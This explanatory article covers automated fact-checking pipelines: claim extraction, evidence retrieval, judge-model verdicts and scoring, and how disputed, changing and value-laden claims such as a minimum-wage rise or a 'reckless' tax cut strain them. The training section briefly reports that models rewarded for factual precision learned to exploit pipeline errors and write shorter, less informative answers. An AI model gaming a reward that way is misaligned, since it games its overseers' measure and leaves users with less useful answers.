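# How automated fact-checking should handle disputed, changing and value-laden claims

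## The steps of a fact verification pipeline and the claims that strain it

Fact-checking means finding out whether a claim made in speech or writing is true. Publishers check claims before they print them, and organisations such as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, check politicians' statements after they are made. Checking one claim can take a professional several hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*.

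Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of the work of checking claims. Most systems are fact verification pipelines, which extract claims from a text, retrieve evidence on each one and give each a verdict, a label such as "supported" or "refuted". Many pipelines then combine the verdicts into one score for the whole text. In recent years, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has often written the text, and a second language model has done most of the checking.

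Pipelines work best on settled facts. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about the minimum wage in their city and reads this:

> The city council passed the rise by 7 votes to 2, and the minimum is now $17 an hour. The rise put low-wage workers out of work, and it caused last week's restaurant closures. It was a reckless giveaway.

The answer is invented but ordinary, and it makes five claims. A pipeline can handle the council vote easily enough, but each of the other four claims poses a different difficulty.

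### From a text to a score

Claim extraction turns a text into a list of atomic claims, each containing one proposition that a reader can check on its own. A language model usually does the splitting. It also has to add context that a sentence takes from the sentences around it. For example, searching for "it caused last week's restaurant closures" is useless until "it" is replaced with "the rise in the city's minimum wage". To provide this context, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after.

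How finely an extractor splits an answer into claims can affect the answer's score. Song and colleagues found that an earlier system turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", and counted each one towards the score. In the wage answer, an extractor might separate "restaurants closed last week" from the claim about what closed them. That extra claim is easy to support, so the answer would gain credit for it.

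Evidence retrieval finds passages that bear on a given claim. For the council vote, the meeting minutes or a local newspaper report would be enough. Some pipelines search a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, and others search the web. VeriScore sends the claim to Google as the query and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Guo and colleagues point out that most systems assume their source is trustworthy, so they treat whatever the search returns as evidence.

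At the verdict step, a judge model (a language model that stands in for a human checker) takes the claim and its passages and assigns a label. VeriScore requires the evidence to support every part of the claim, so a report of a 6–3 vote would leave the vote claim unsupported even if the report confirmed that the rise had passed.

Judge models err mostly towards acceptance. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often verifiers label an unsupported claim as supported. On one of their two test sets, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, working without search, did so for 69% of the unsupported claims. Their own verifier, which does search, did so for 42%. Instead of following the fixed order of steps, their verifier uses a single trained model that groups related claims, decides when to search and reuses what it has found. It needs about three searches per answer, compared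 with 16 to 107 for the older pipelines in the comparison. Like those pipelines, it labels each claim as supported or unsupported.

Aggregation takes in all the verdicts and gives out one number. The basic score is factual precision:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{extracted claims}}$$

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) defines a language model's score as the average of this fraction over its answers, excluding prompts it declines to answer. The score measures precision and ignores coverage, so an answer with only one safe fact gets a perfect score. Several later formulas add a term to account for coverage.

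The same wage answer can get different factual precision scores, depending on what the search finds and which claims the extractor keeps. If a pipeline finds support only for the council vote and the $17, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. If the search also happened to find a study that found job losses, the score would be 3/5. If the extractor had instead dropped "reckless giveaway" as an opinion, the score would be 2/4.

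### Why "supported" and not "true"

A system reaches a verdict by comparing a claim with some passages, and in many cases it never assesses the passages themselves. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" wherever a system uses evidence. Min and colleagues similarly define their score by whether a given source supports a claim, and they want that source to be one the score's users already trust.

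The caution matters even more for the negative label. One of the unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined was that Kang Ji-hwan, a South Korean actor, had given money to charities. The claim was labelled "not supported" because his Wikipedia page did not mention any donations, though he may well have made some. Such gaps are common. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. VeriScore labels both the 9 and the 135 "unsupported", so that label should not be read as "false".

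Even a carefully worded verdict leaves open whether the claim is true, because the verdict depends on the choice of source. A pipeline that searched only trade union publications and another that searched only a restaurant association's could reach opposite verdicts on whether the wage rise led to job losses, and each verdict would be correct relative to its own evidence. A reader who sees "supported" without the name of the source will probably take it to mean "true".

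### Two lines of origin

Computer scientists took their first fact-checking verdicts from journalists. PolitiFact rates statements on a scale that includes true, mostly true and half true. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel released 221 claims that PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had already checked (Thorne and Vlachos, *Automated Fact Checking*, 2018). Vlachos and Riedel also proposed treating fact-checking as a sequence of components that identify claims, find evidence and produce verdicts. The Liar dataset followed in 2017, with about 12,800 claims in six grades.

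The journalists' scales turned out to be hard to use. Thorne and Vlachos describe the reasoning behind the grades as complex and sometimes inconsistent. Guo and colleagues add that a grade such as "half true" often covers a statement with several parts. For example, a politician takes credit for improvements in both unemployment and productivity when only one improved, and the fact-checker gives the whole statement a middle grade. Judging each part separately avoids this.

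FEVER, a 2018 dataset, replaced the scale with three labels. Its annotators altered Wikipedia sentences to produce about 185,000 claims, and a system must label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, it must also return the sentences that justify its choice, and a correct label with the wrong sentences counts as an error. Thorne, who led the work on FEVER, and Vlachos acknowledge that such a verdict is a complete fact-check only if one treats Wikipedia as containing all the world's knowledge.

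The other line of work began with the need to grade what language models write. A single verdict on a long answer is not very informative, because the answer mixes true and false claims. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained both supported and unsupported information. They prompted three systems for biographies of 183 people, then had one group of annotators divide the text into atomic facts and another check those facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's score, the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported, was 58%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, and its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

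SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. VeriScore, published the same year, objected that both predecessors treated every sentence as checkable. It extracts only the claims it classifies as verifiable.

### What people use the verdicts for

The most familiar use of these pipelines is as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart covering seven of its models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family, shows how often they make unsupported claims on FActScore's biography prompts and on LongFact, a question set from the team behind SAFE. A benchmark's overall score can still be accurate despite a fair number of wrong verdicts, provided the errors in each direction cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately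 than a smaller model, but its mistakes were mostly wrong "supported" verdicts, which inflated the total. The smaller model, paired with a second statistical check, erred in both directions and came closer to the human score for two of the three systems.

Pipeline errors matter more in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that scored higher. If a verification pipeline supplies the reward, the model can learn to exploit any error the pipeline makes consistently. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made VeriScore part of the reward after cutting the time it needs per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Rewarding precision alone taught models to write shorter, less informative answers. The use of such pipelines in training has nonetheless spread. Amatya,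 Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods of training for factuality, three of which score the claims in long answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses one pipeline design both to prepare training data and to grade the resulting models, with two labels for the training data and three for part of the grading.

The remaining use is the public fact-check, which delivers individual verdicts, so errors can't average out across many claims. This was an early goal of the field. In a sample of 100 research papers, *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023) counted 22% whose goal was to automate fact-checking fully and 18% whose goal was to assist professional or citizen journalists.

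Current systems still leave the decisive judgement to people. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer now produces 52% of the Community Notes (corrections attached to posts on the social network X) that raters find helpful and that X shows widely, but users decide which notes appear. In 2026, CheckThat!, a series of shared research tasks, extended its pipeline from brief explanations of a verdict to full fact-checking articles. One entry, *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), gives its language model the human fact-checker's verdict first and then has it write an article that reaches the same conclusion.

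### Contested, evolving and value-laden claims

Min and colleagues' score assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that passages in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they roughly meet these conditions, and they warn against using the score on debatable facts or on sources that often contradict one another. Even among biographies, of 30 unsupported claims they examined from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, five were subjective and one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

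The wage answer breaks these conditions much more often. Only its claim about the council vote can easily be labeled true or false, because the official record settles it for readers whatever their politics and will still settle it next year.

- "The minimum is now $17" is true until the next adjustment and false from the day after, so a label means little without a date.
- "The rise cost low-wage workers jobs" is a matter on which competent economists disagree, and a plain "true" or "false" would present one camp's findings as the result.
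- "It caused last week's restaurant closures" may be right, but a week later there may be little to go on beyond what the owners have told reporters, and a firm label would turn a guess into a finding.
- "It was a reckless giveaway" weighs one group's gains against another group's costs, and no document can settle that for a reader who weighs them differently.

The jobs claim is a contested claim, meaning that credible evidence conflicts or competent experts disagree about it. The $17 claim and the closures claim are both evolving claims, the first because the fact itself changes and the second because evidence about a past event is still coming in. "Reckless giveaway" is a value-laden claim, one that contains an evaluation, either openly or in its choice of words.

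These claims need different remedies. Stating a date fully fixes the $17 claim. Payroll records or bankruptcy filings may settle the closures claim once they become available. More research may or may not bring economists to agree on the jobs claim, so a pipeline needs a way to report their disagreement in the meantime. Evidence can establish what the rise cost and who paid, but no amount of it can establish that the rise was reckless. A claim can also move from one kind to another. For example, if analysts interpret the closure records in opposite ways, that evolving claim becomes a contested one.

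Existing tests are a poor guide to how often pipelines have to handle such claims. In the human check of 320 claims by Song and colleagues, only seven had search results both for and against some part of them. But those claims came from answers to prompts such as requests for biographies, history questions and passages from recent books. A sample of answers about wages, immigration or drug policy would probably contain far more claims with conflicting evidence.

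## Separating the checkable part of a statement from its evaluation

Fact-checking a value-laden claim can go wrong as early as extraction. Depending on its prompt, the extractor may pass "it was a reckless giveaway" to the search step like any other claim, drop it, or keep only part of it.

### What each extractor keeps

FActScore's extractor keeps opinions as well as facts. The human annotators whom Min and colleagues hired could mark a fact as irrelevant to the biography's subject, but they had no label for opinions, so an opinion counted as an error unless Wikipedia supported it. In one case, PerplexityAI wrote that the achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman would prove as heroic as those of the characters he played. It had copied the sentence from Wikipedia, which quotes a journalist at *The Guardian*, but left out the attribution. If PerplexityAI had named the journalist, the sentence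 would have been a factual claim about what he wrote.

SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction instructions almost unchanged, then uses a model to classify each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. Relevance is different from checkability, so this step can keep an opinion that is on topic and remove a plain fact. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims. Of those removed, 58% were relevant, including the construction date of a Sicilian castle, which was cut from an answer about what castles looked like at their peak. The rest were tautologies or not claims at all. This error rate is only rough, because it comes from five texts tested by a competing team.

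For VeriScore, Song and colleagues count a claim as verifiable if it describes a single event or state, with whatever time and place are needed to identify it. The prompt excludes personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions and advice, and keeps quotations word for word, with their source if there is one. The filter works well on clear cases. It extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from GPT-4's stories. Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's, which were produced without the relevance check, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

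Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured how much claim extractors leave out, which a preference between two lists of claims does not show. Three annotators labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. The researchers then ran several extractors, all using GPT-4o, and compared the results with the labels. When only part of a sentence is checkable, their own extractor, Claimify, rewrites the sentence to keep only that part.

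| Extractor | Sentences with a claim that it missed | Sentences without a claim from which it extracted one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (apparently without its relevance check) | 0.5% | 93.5% |
| VeriScore | 32.2% | 2.1% |
| Claimify | 6.1% | 11.7% |

SAFE wrongly treats nearly all the opinion and advice as checkable, while VeriScore misses about a third of the sentences that contain something to check. Claimify performs best overall, but one of its two developers also annotated the data and settled disagreements over labels, which may inflate the score of a tool built to the same definition.

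Later prompts still follow different rules. The extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) accepts any assertion that could be true or false and errs on the side of extracting too much, while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bars any "subjective judgment, evaluation, or opinion". Hedged statements raise a separate problem. The prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) has the model replace wording such as "may be" with the factual association behind it, provided that documentation or a community consensus supports that association. "The rise may have cost jobs" could then become "the rise cost jobs", and the fact-checker would hold the writer to a stronger claim than they made. VeriScore's ban on hypotheticals could instead remove the sentence.

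A pipeline can also keep evaluations and give them their own label. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations with chatbots. It marks subjective statements "out-of-scope", which separates them from statements that lack evidence and from those that the evidence contradicts. In 140 conversations, human annotators marked 227 of 888 claims out-of-scope and 213 as lacking evidence. The annotators also rechecked the original datasets' verdicts and newly judged 52 chatbot turns unverifiable, 18 of them because of a subjective or uncertain statement that earlier annotators had accepted as verified.

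Agreement among Lewis and colleagues' annotators was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 across the five labels (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But one example Lewis and colleagues give of an out-of-scope claim is that a speaker's favourite painter is Claude Monet, which is much easier to classify than "reckless".

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Agreement between Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators rose from an alpha of 0.44 at the start to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements over two practice rounds. On the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident, agreement was 0.86, so most sentences are fairly easy to annotate and the difficulty is in the rest.

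Their guidelines classify "Technological progress should be inclusive" as an opinion, and almost anyone would agree. They also classify as opinion the statement that using AI is essential for maximising productivity, although a study of firms that don't use AI would provide direct evidence for or against it. A filter based on these guidelines removes some contested factual claims along with the evaluations, before anyone has looked for evidence.

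One method may also remove an evaluative word that another keeps in a checkable claim. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines reduce "playing a pivotal role" in a project to involvement in it. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained a faster version of VeriScore on VeriScore's output. In their sample output, a text calls the events of 1215 in England "a pivotal moment". The extracted claim is that Magna Carta "is considered a pivotal moment", and the verdict is "Supported". The extractor has turned an evaluation into a report of what people think, which is easy to confirm.

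"Reckless" is harder to separate than "pivotal" because it both describes and condemns. Philosophers call such words thick terms. If somebody calls a driver reckless, the listener learns something about how the driver behaved, which "bad driver" would not convey, and that the speaker disapproves.

Quantities and definitions can carry values less visibly. There is no set size at which a tax cut becomes "massive". "The middle class" might mean the middle fifth of households by income, or everyone between two thirds of the median income and twice the median. The same law can help one of these groups more than the other, so choosing a definition also means choosing whose gains to count. Verbs can be just as imprecise. Song and colleagues' three annotators could not agree at all on the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified his reputation" as one of the world's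 best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation and still not know whether the victory solidified the reputation.

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that nobody can cleanly divide a thick term into a description and an evaluation. His main example is "cruel". On an older view, which R. M. Hare defended, the word combines a neutral description, such as "causing deep suffering", with a condemnation, and a careful speaker could state the first without the second. Putnam replied that the neutral description picks out the wrong cases. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel, while someone who sets out to corrupt a gifted young person so that the talent goes to waste is cruel even if the victim feels no pain. To see what the cruel cases have in common, one has to understand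 what people object to when they use the word. Yet people also use it to make factual claims, as when a historian explains a rebellion by citing the ruler's cruelty.

Defenders of the split can answer that a description may exist even if nobody can state it in one phrase. A pipeline's designer does not have to settle the matter, because Putnam was attacking the idea that every judgement falls into one class or the other. He accepted that distinguishing factual from ethical judgements can be useful for particular purposes, and checking claims is one of them.

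His argument does change how a pipeline should use the distinction. If "reckless" has no neutral equivalent, an extractor that paraphrases it changes what the speaker said. It is safer to show the original word and present the facts as evidence for or against it. Suppose a government had set money aside to pay for its tax cut, and every official forecast showed no rise in debt. A pipeline could then report that the usual grounds for calling the cut reckless are missing, without marking "reckless" as false.

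Removing every evaluation can also violate epistemic neutrality. Hardly anyone disputes that a regime that tortured its prisoners was cruel, but VeriScore's prompt makes no exception for evaluations that nearly everyone shares. A pipeline that labels the statement an opinion presents a settled question as an open one.

Attribution partly solves this problem. A fact-checker can verify whether the opposition leader called the tax cut reckless, and could have checked the sentence about Boseman in the same way if it had been attributed. But the extractor has to identify whose evaluation it is, and writers often leave that unclear. Claimify discards a sentence that begins "According to CNN" and praises solar power, because the forecast at its end could be CNN's or the writer's own.

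### The dispute over fact-checking itself

Political scientists raised related objections to human fact-checkers well before language models were used for fact-checking. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers for rating statements that contain several facts as though they contained only one, and for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened. They argued that fact-checkers who do this assume that facts are unambiguous and that politicians therefore cannot genuinely debate them. A politician whose claim conflicts with the fact-checker's version then looks like a liar. Uscinski and Butler called this a "naïve political epistemology".

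Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that the two critics had drawn on outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, had overgeneralised, and had not backed some of their anecdotes with numbers. She presented a study that found high consistency in fact-checking, and argued that the practice remains useful as long as unambiguous deception continues. Uscinski (2015) answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement does not establish accuracy, because fact-checkers with the same political bias would also agree. He added that Amazeen had not distinguished verifiable facts from predictions and contestable claims about causes.

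Automated pipelines make it possible to test whether some faults in fact-checking can be corrected. Splitting a statement into atomic claims means that each fact gets its own rating, at least when the extractor works correctly. VeriScore's prompt excludes hypotheticals, and Claimify removes speculation about what could happen. These were faults of method, so fact-checkers can correct them by improving the method, without giving up on fact-checking.

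Uscinski is right that agreement does not show that a judgment is correct. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators agreed more after discussing their differences, which shows that they had learned to apply the same convention, but not that the convention was correct. Amazeen's finding that fact-checkers' verdicts match still refutes the weaker criticism that the verdicts are arbitrary, since arbitrary verdicts would not match.

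The objection about causes is harder to answer. VeriScore's prompt does not exclude causal claims, so "the tax cut slowed growth" can pass as a simple fact even when economists disagree about it. But Uscinski's distinction between verifiable facts and contestable causes is not sharp. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is causal, yet it is better supported than many dates in biographies. A pipeline that refused all causal claims would reject this one along with the doubtful ones. It is better to keep causal claims and report how strong the evidence for each one is.

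### Splitting "the reckless tax cut failed the middle class"

Suppose an opposition politician in a fictional country says in a speech that "the reckless tax cut failed the middle class". Parliament cut income tax two years ago. Tax records show that households in the middle fifth by income now pay an average of $600 a year less, and the finance minister had promised them a saving of $1,500. Before the vote, the treasury forecast that the cut would add $200 billion to the national debt, and the law contained nothing to offset it.

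Each of those statements is a factual claim that a pipeline can check against a document. None of them appears in the politician's sentence, which explicitly states only that there was a tax cut. The extractor therefore has to identify what a reader would need to know to judge the sentence, and mark these claims as its own additions so that nobody attributes them to the politician.

"Failed" needs a standard, and the sentence doesn't include one. The cut fell $900 short of the minister's promise, but it succeeded if the standard is whether middle-income households pay less tax than before. A third standard is whether they gained as large a share of their income as the richest households did, and the pipeline would still have to find a figure for that. If the pipeline picks one of these standards without disclosing it, the verdict reflects the designer's choice of standard.

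The pipeline should first look for the standard in the rest of the speech. If the politician has just quoted the minister's promise, the pipeline can use that promise as the standard and say so. If the speech contains no standard, the pipeline can name two or three plausible ones and give the result under each. It should also report only what the records show, which is a $600 difference in tax paid. Whether the cut also raised or lowered wages depends on what would have happened without it, and economists may well disagree about that.

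"Reckless" comes last. The forecast and the missing offset are the grounds that a critic would give for the word. A supporter of the cut could accept both and reply that the economy was in recession and the risk was worth taking. What then divides them is how much risk a government may take with public money. The pipeline can attribute that judgement to the politician and leave it without a verdict. The published result might read:

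> Parliament cut income tax two years ago, and households in the middle fifth now pay an average of $600 less a year. The finance minister had promised them $1,500. Before the vote, the treasury forecast that the cut would add $200 billion to the debt, and the law did nothing to offset it. Whether this was reckless depends on how much risk to the public finances you are willing to accept, and we do not rate it.

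A pipeline can get the same sentence wrong by dropping the evaluation and then giving a verdict on the whole sentence. Dropping the evaluation is often harmless. From a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, Claimify removed the adjective and kept the number. But if the politician's sentence is reduced to "there was a tax cut", which the evidence supports, and the screen shows a green tick beside the original sentence, readers will take the accusation as confirmed. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that many claims are correct but misleading without extra context, and that helping the audience understand such nuances is a key part of a professional fact-checker's job. The wording "is considered" also makes the accusation look confirmed, because a search for people who consider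 the tax cut reckless will certainly find some.

The opposite mistake is to mark the evaluation false. An extractor that keeps everything will produce the claim "the tax cut was reckless". The judge model finds no document that establishes it and returns "not supported", the same label it would give an invented date. A reader who sees that label will probably conclude that the cut was prudent, so the label favors the government in a dispute about values.

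Either mistake favours one party if the extractor recognises one party's evaluative words more readily than the other's. "Reckless" looks like an opinion, while "tax relief" looks like the name of a policy, though it implies that the tax was a burden. A designer can look for this bias by describing the same law in each side's vocabulary and comparing which claims the extractor keeps.

### Whether judge models find opinions harder than facts

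In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) found that judge models made more mistakes on factual claims than on opinions. They assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024, that fact-checking organisations had already rated. They reduced the ratings to true and false, counting "mostly false" and "partly false or misleading" as false. Five language models then judged each claim "true", "false" or "no verdict" without searching for evidence. GPT-3.5 had sorted the claims by their framing, classing 40% as assertions of fact and 60% as expressions of belief or interpretation.

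| Model | Accuracy on claims stated as facts | Accuracy on claims expressed as opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

All five models did worse on the claims stated as facts than on opinions. For GPT-3.5, the odds of an error were still 2.7 times lower for opinions in a regression that controlled for other features, such as language and the age of the claim.

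GPT-4o was the most accurate model overall, at 73% of the claims it answered, but it declined to give a verdict on 43% of claims. Llama 3.1 8B declined about 10%. On 3,033 newer claims, from August 2024 to February 2025, GPT-4o declined 52%. The models did not decline opinions consistently more often than facts. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models, especially those that use search.

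Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on tone and plausibility than on knowledge. They may be right, but "opinion" in their study does not mean a value judgement. They filtered out claims without enough text to check, and every remaining claim already had a fact-checker's verdict. The "opinions" include a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory, which is a false statement of fact, and an Italian headline about how much Italy and Europe spend on immigration, which asserts nothing. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-3.5's labels by hand and accepted 48, but they too were judging how each claim was framed. They also do not report what share of each group was false. If the opinions included more falsehoods, a model that tends to answer "false" would score higher on them even if it were no better at assessing them.

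The study is therefore not evidence that language models are good at judging evaluations, but its labels show how many checkable claims an extractor could lose if it recognised opinions by their tone. A filter that discarded every claim GPT-3.5 labelled as opinion would have removed about 37,000 claims that fact-checkers had been able to rate, including the one about the laboratory.

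## Fixing the date at which a claim is judged

The claim "the minimum is now $17" lacks only a date, as do many claims about who runs a company, what a product costs or what a law allows. A pipeline still has to choose the right date and find evidence that applies to that date.

### Reference time and claim period

To judge a claim whose truth can change over time, a pipeline needs a reference time, a stated date for which it judges the claim true or false. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Alice is the CEO of Company X", with a reference time of January 2025. The right verdict depends on whether Alice was CEO in January 2025, even if the check is run a year later.

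A claim also has a claim period, which *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) defines as the interval during which the statement must hold for the claim to be true. For "Alice is the CEO", the claim period is the reference time, but for "Alice was the CEO in 2019", it is 2019 regardless of the reference time.

The right reference time depends on what the verdict is for. To grade a writer, a pipeline should use the date of writing, because a writer cannot be blamed for later changes. To tell readers whether a statement still holds, it should use the date on which they read it. An old text may need both verdicts. The designer should also apply the same rule to every text. A pipeline that judged the government's unemployment figures as of the day of the speech, but the opposition's as of today, would favour the government even if every verdict were correct for its date.

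### How PASS-FC gives a claim a date

PASS-FC is a pipeline that attaches a claim period to each atomic claim before searching. A language model reads the claim together with the text it came from and looks for a date. Zhuang illustrates the rules with a theme-park attraction and a reference time of 21 December 2024:

| Claim | Rule | Claim period |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone in 2010 | Take the stated date | 2010 |
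| Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone three years ago | Count back from the reference time | 21 December 2021 |
| Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone | Use the reference time | 21 December 2024 |

If the surrounding text implies a date, the model is prompted to use that date. This helps when, for example, a passage about 1995 slips into the present tense.

For undated claims, the model is prompted to write "Now", and the program then replaces that word with the reference time. The model must not fill in today's date itself, because it may be running long after the reference time.

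The pipeline then searches, and a judge model labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A claim counts as supported only if the evidence covers the whole claim period. A park map from 2019 would not support the undated claim in the table, even if it showed a Madagascar zone.

This coverage rule suits lasting states better than events. A claim that someone was mayor throughout 2010 needs evidence covering January to December. But one dated report is enough to show that someone won a medal in 2010, and a pipeline that applied the rule literally would reject that claim even when it was true.

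One of Zhuang's test cases is the claim, dated 26 July 2023, that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors. One search result gave 94 reactors as of April 2024, which a check that ignored dates could easily have taken as support. The judge model instead relied on a figure of 93 for 1 August 2023, marked the claim contradicted and gave 93 as the correction. An annual series in the same results gives 92 for 2022 and 93 for 2023, and the quoted results do not show whether the count had risen by 26 July. The claim is contradicted whether the count was 92 or 93, but the correction does not meet the coverage rule.

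When Zhuang removed the dating step, average accuracy over five test sets fell from 76.0% to 74.1%, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This was the largest drop from removing any one component, though removing the step that selects credible sources lowered accuracy almost as much, to 74.4%. The average probably understates the value of dating for claims that change, because the test sets also include settled facts.

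Even when every claim has a date, a pipeline can miss a false order of events. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that the American congressman Adam Schiff gave his account of President Trump's call with Ukraine's president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the memorandum came out a day before Schiff's account. If an extractor splits the sentence into one claim per event, both claims are true and the error is missed, so the extractor needs to keep the order of events as a separate claim.

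### A $17 minimum wage at two dates

New York City's minimum wage is a real example of the wage claim. It was $16.50 an hour in 2025 and rose to $17 at the start of 2026, according to CNYBJ's *New York state's minimum wage rises 50 cents per hour* (2026). Suppose a chatbot says "the minimum wage in New York City is now $17 an hour". "Now" doesn't specify a date, so the claim period is the reference time.

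- With a reference time of 15 December 2025, the rate is $16.50 and the claim is contradicted.
- With a reference time of 15 June 2026, the claim is supported by the city's official page, NYC Business' *Minimum Wage*, which gives $17 as the rate from 1 January 2026.

A pipeline with no reference time would judge claims by whatever its search returned on the day it ran. If someone ran it in June 2026 on answers saved the previous December, it would probably approve answers of $17, which were wrong when saved, and reject answers of $16.50, which were correct.

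The city's page gives a start date but no end date. To support the claim that the minimum was $17 throughout 2026, a pipeline also needs evidence that the rate did not change during the year. State law, as published in Justia's *2025 New York Laws* (2025), supplies this evidence because it requires the state's labour commissioner to set a new rate every year from 1 January 2027, in line with consumer prices.

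The law also shows when the verdict is likely to expire, so the pipeline can store a date for the next check. It might publish "Supported as of 15 June 2026; the rate is due for adjustment on 1 January 2027". Few facts change on a schedule like this. A chief executive can leave on any day, so a pipeline should recheck claims about office-holders often, or at least print the date beside the verdict.

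### What judge models do with a stated date

Niwa and colleagues built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set from October 2026 in which every label has a reference time. They took 85 questions that came from misleading posts on Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators judged each claim against pages from an approved list of websites. Unless a claim specified a date, they judged it as of the day the team collected the evidence.

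| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Impossible to evaluate, such as value judgements | 175 | 9.1% |

The answers to 39 of the 85 questions, or 46%, can change. Of these, 21 could change within a year, including whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. The other 18 concern matters that change more slowly, such as laws and official standards. The remaining 46 questions, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, have stable answers.

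Niwa and colleagues then tested six models on the claims with and without the reference time, under four conditions ranging from no evidence to a set of up to ten web pages. They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight.

Llama-3.1-Swallow changed the most, rising from 0.458 to 0.521 with the set of pages. Mistral-Nemo-Ja rose from 0.629 to 0.664 with the one page the annotators had relied on. Qwen3-Swallow never improved, and it fell from 0.695 to 0.666 with only the deciding passage. Each of these three models had a statistically significant change in at least one condition, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and LLM-jp-4 had none.

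Niwa and colleagues suggest that the three affected models may store facts together with dates. But stating the date could do little to help in their test, because more than half of the questions have stable answers and the stated date matched the date of the evidence. A model that relied only on the pages would usually be right. A harder test would pair pages from one year with questions about another. JSFactCheckBench cannot be used for this because each of its labels holds for only one date.

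### Why models with search repeat old facts

A model can be given the date and search results that contain the current fact, and still give the old one. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models they tested. The facts included company officers, athletes' clubs, quarterly revenues and warnings on drug labels. Every prompt stated the date.

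In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but the model answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results.

Search still helped a great deal. Without it, the models judged claims about the changed facts correctly only about half the time. With it, Luna correctly answered 93.5% of the plain questions it attempted. In a second test, Luna and six other model set-ups all received the same ten search results for each fact, and their accuracy ranged from 86% to 95%.

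The remaining errors were concentrated in answers based only on snippets, the short extracts on a results page. In the second test, 6.4% of these answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For athletes' clubs, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%, excluding Luna. Snippets on this subject often included both the current and former clubs. They contained the current club for 72% of the athletes and the former one for 70%.

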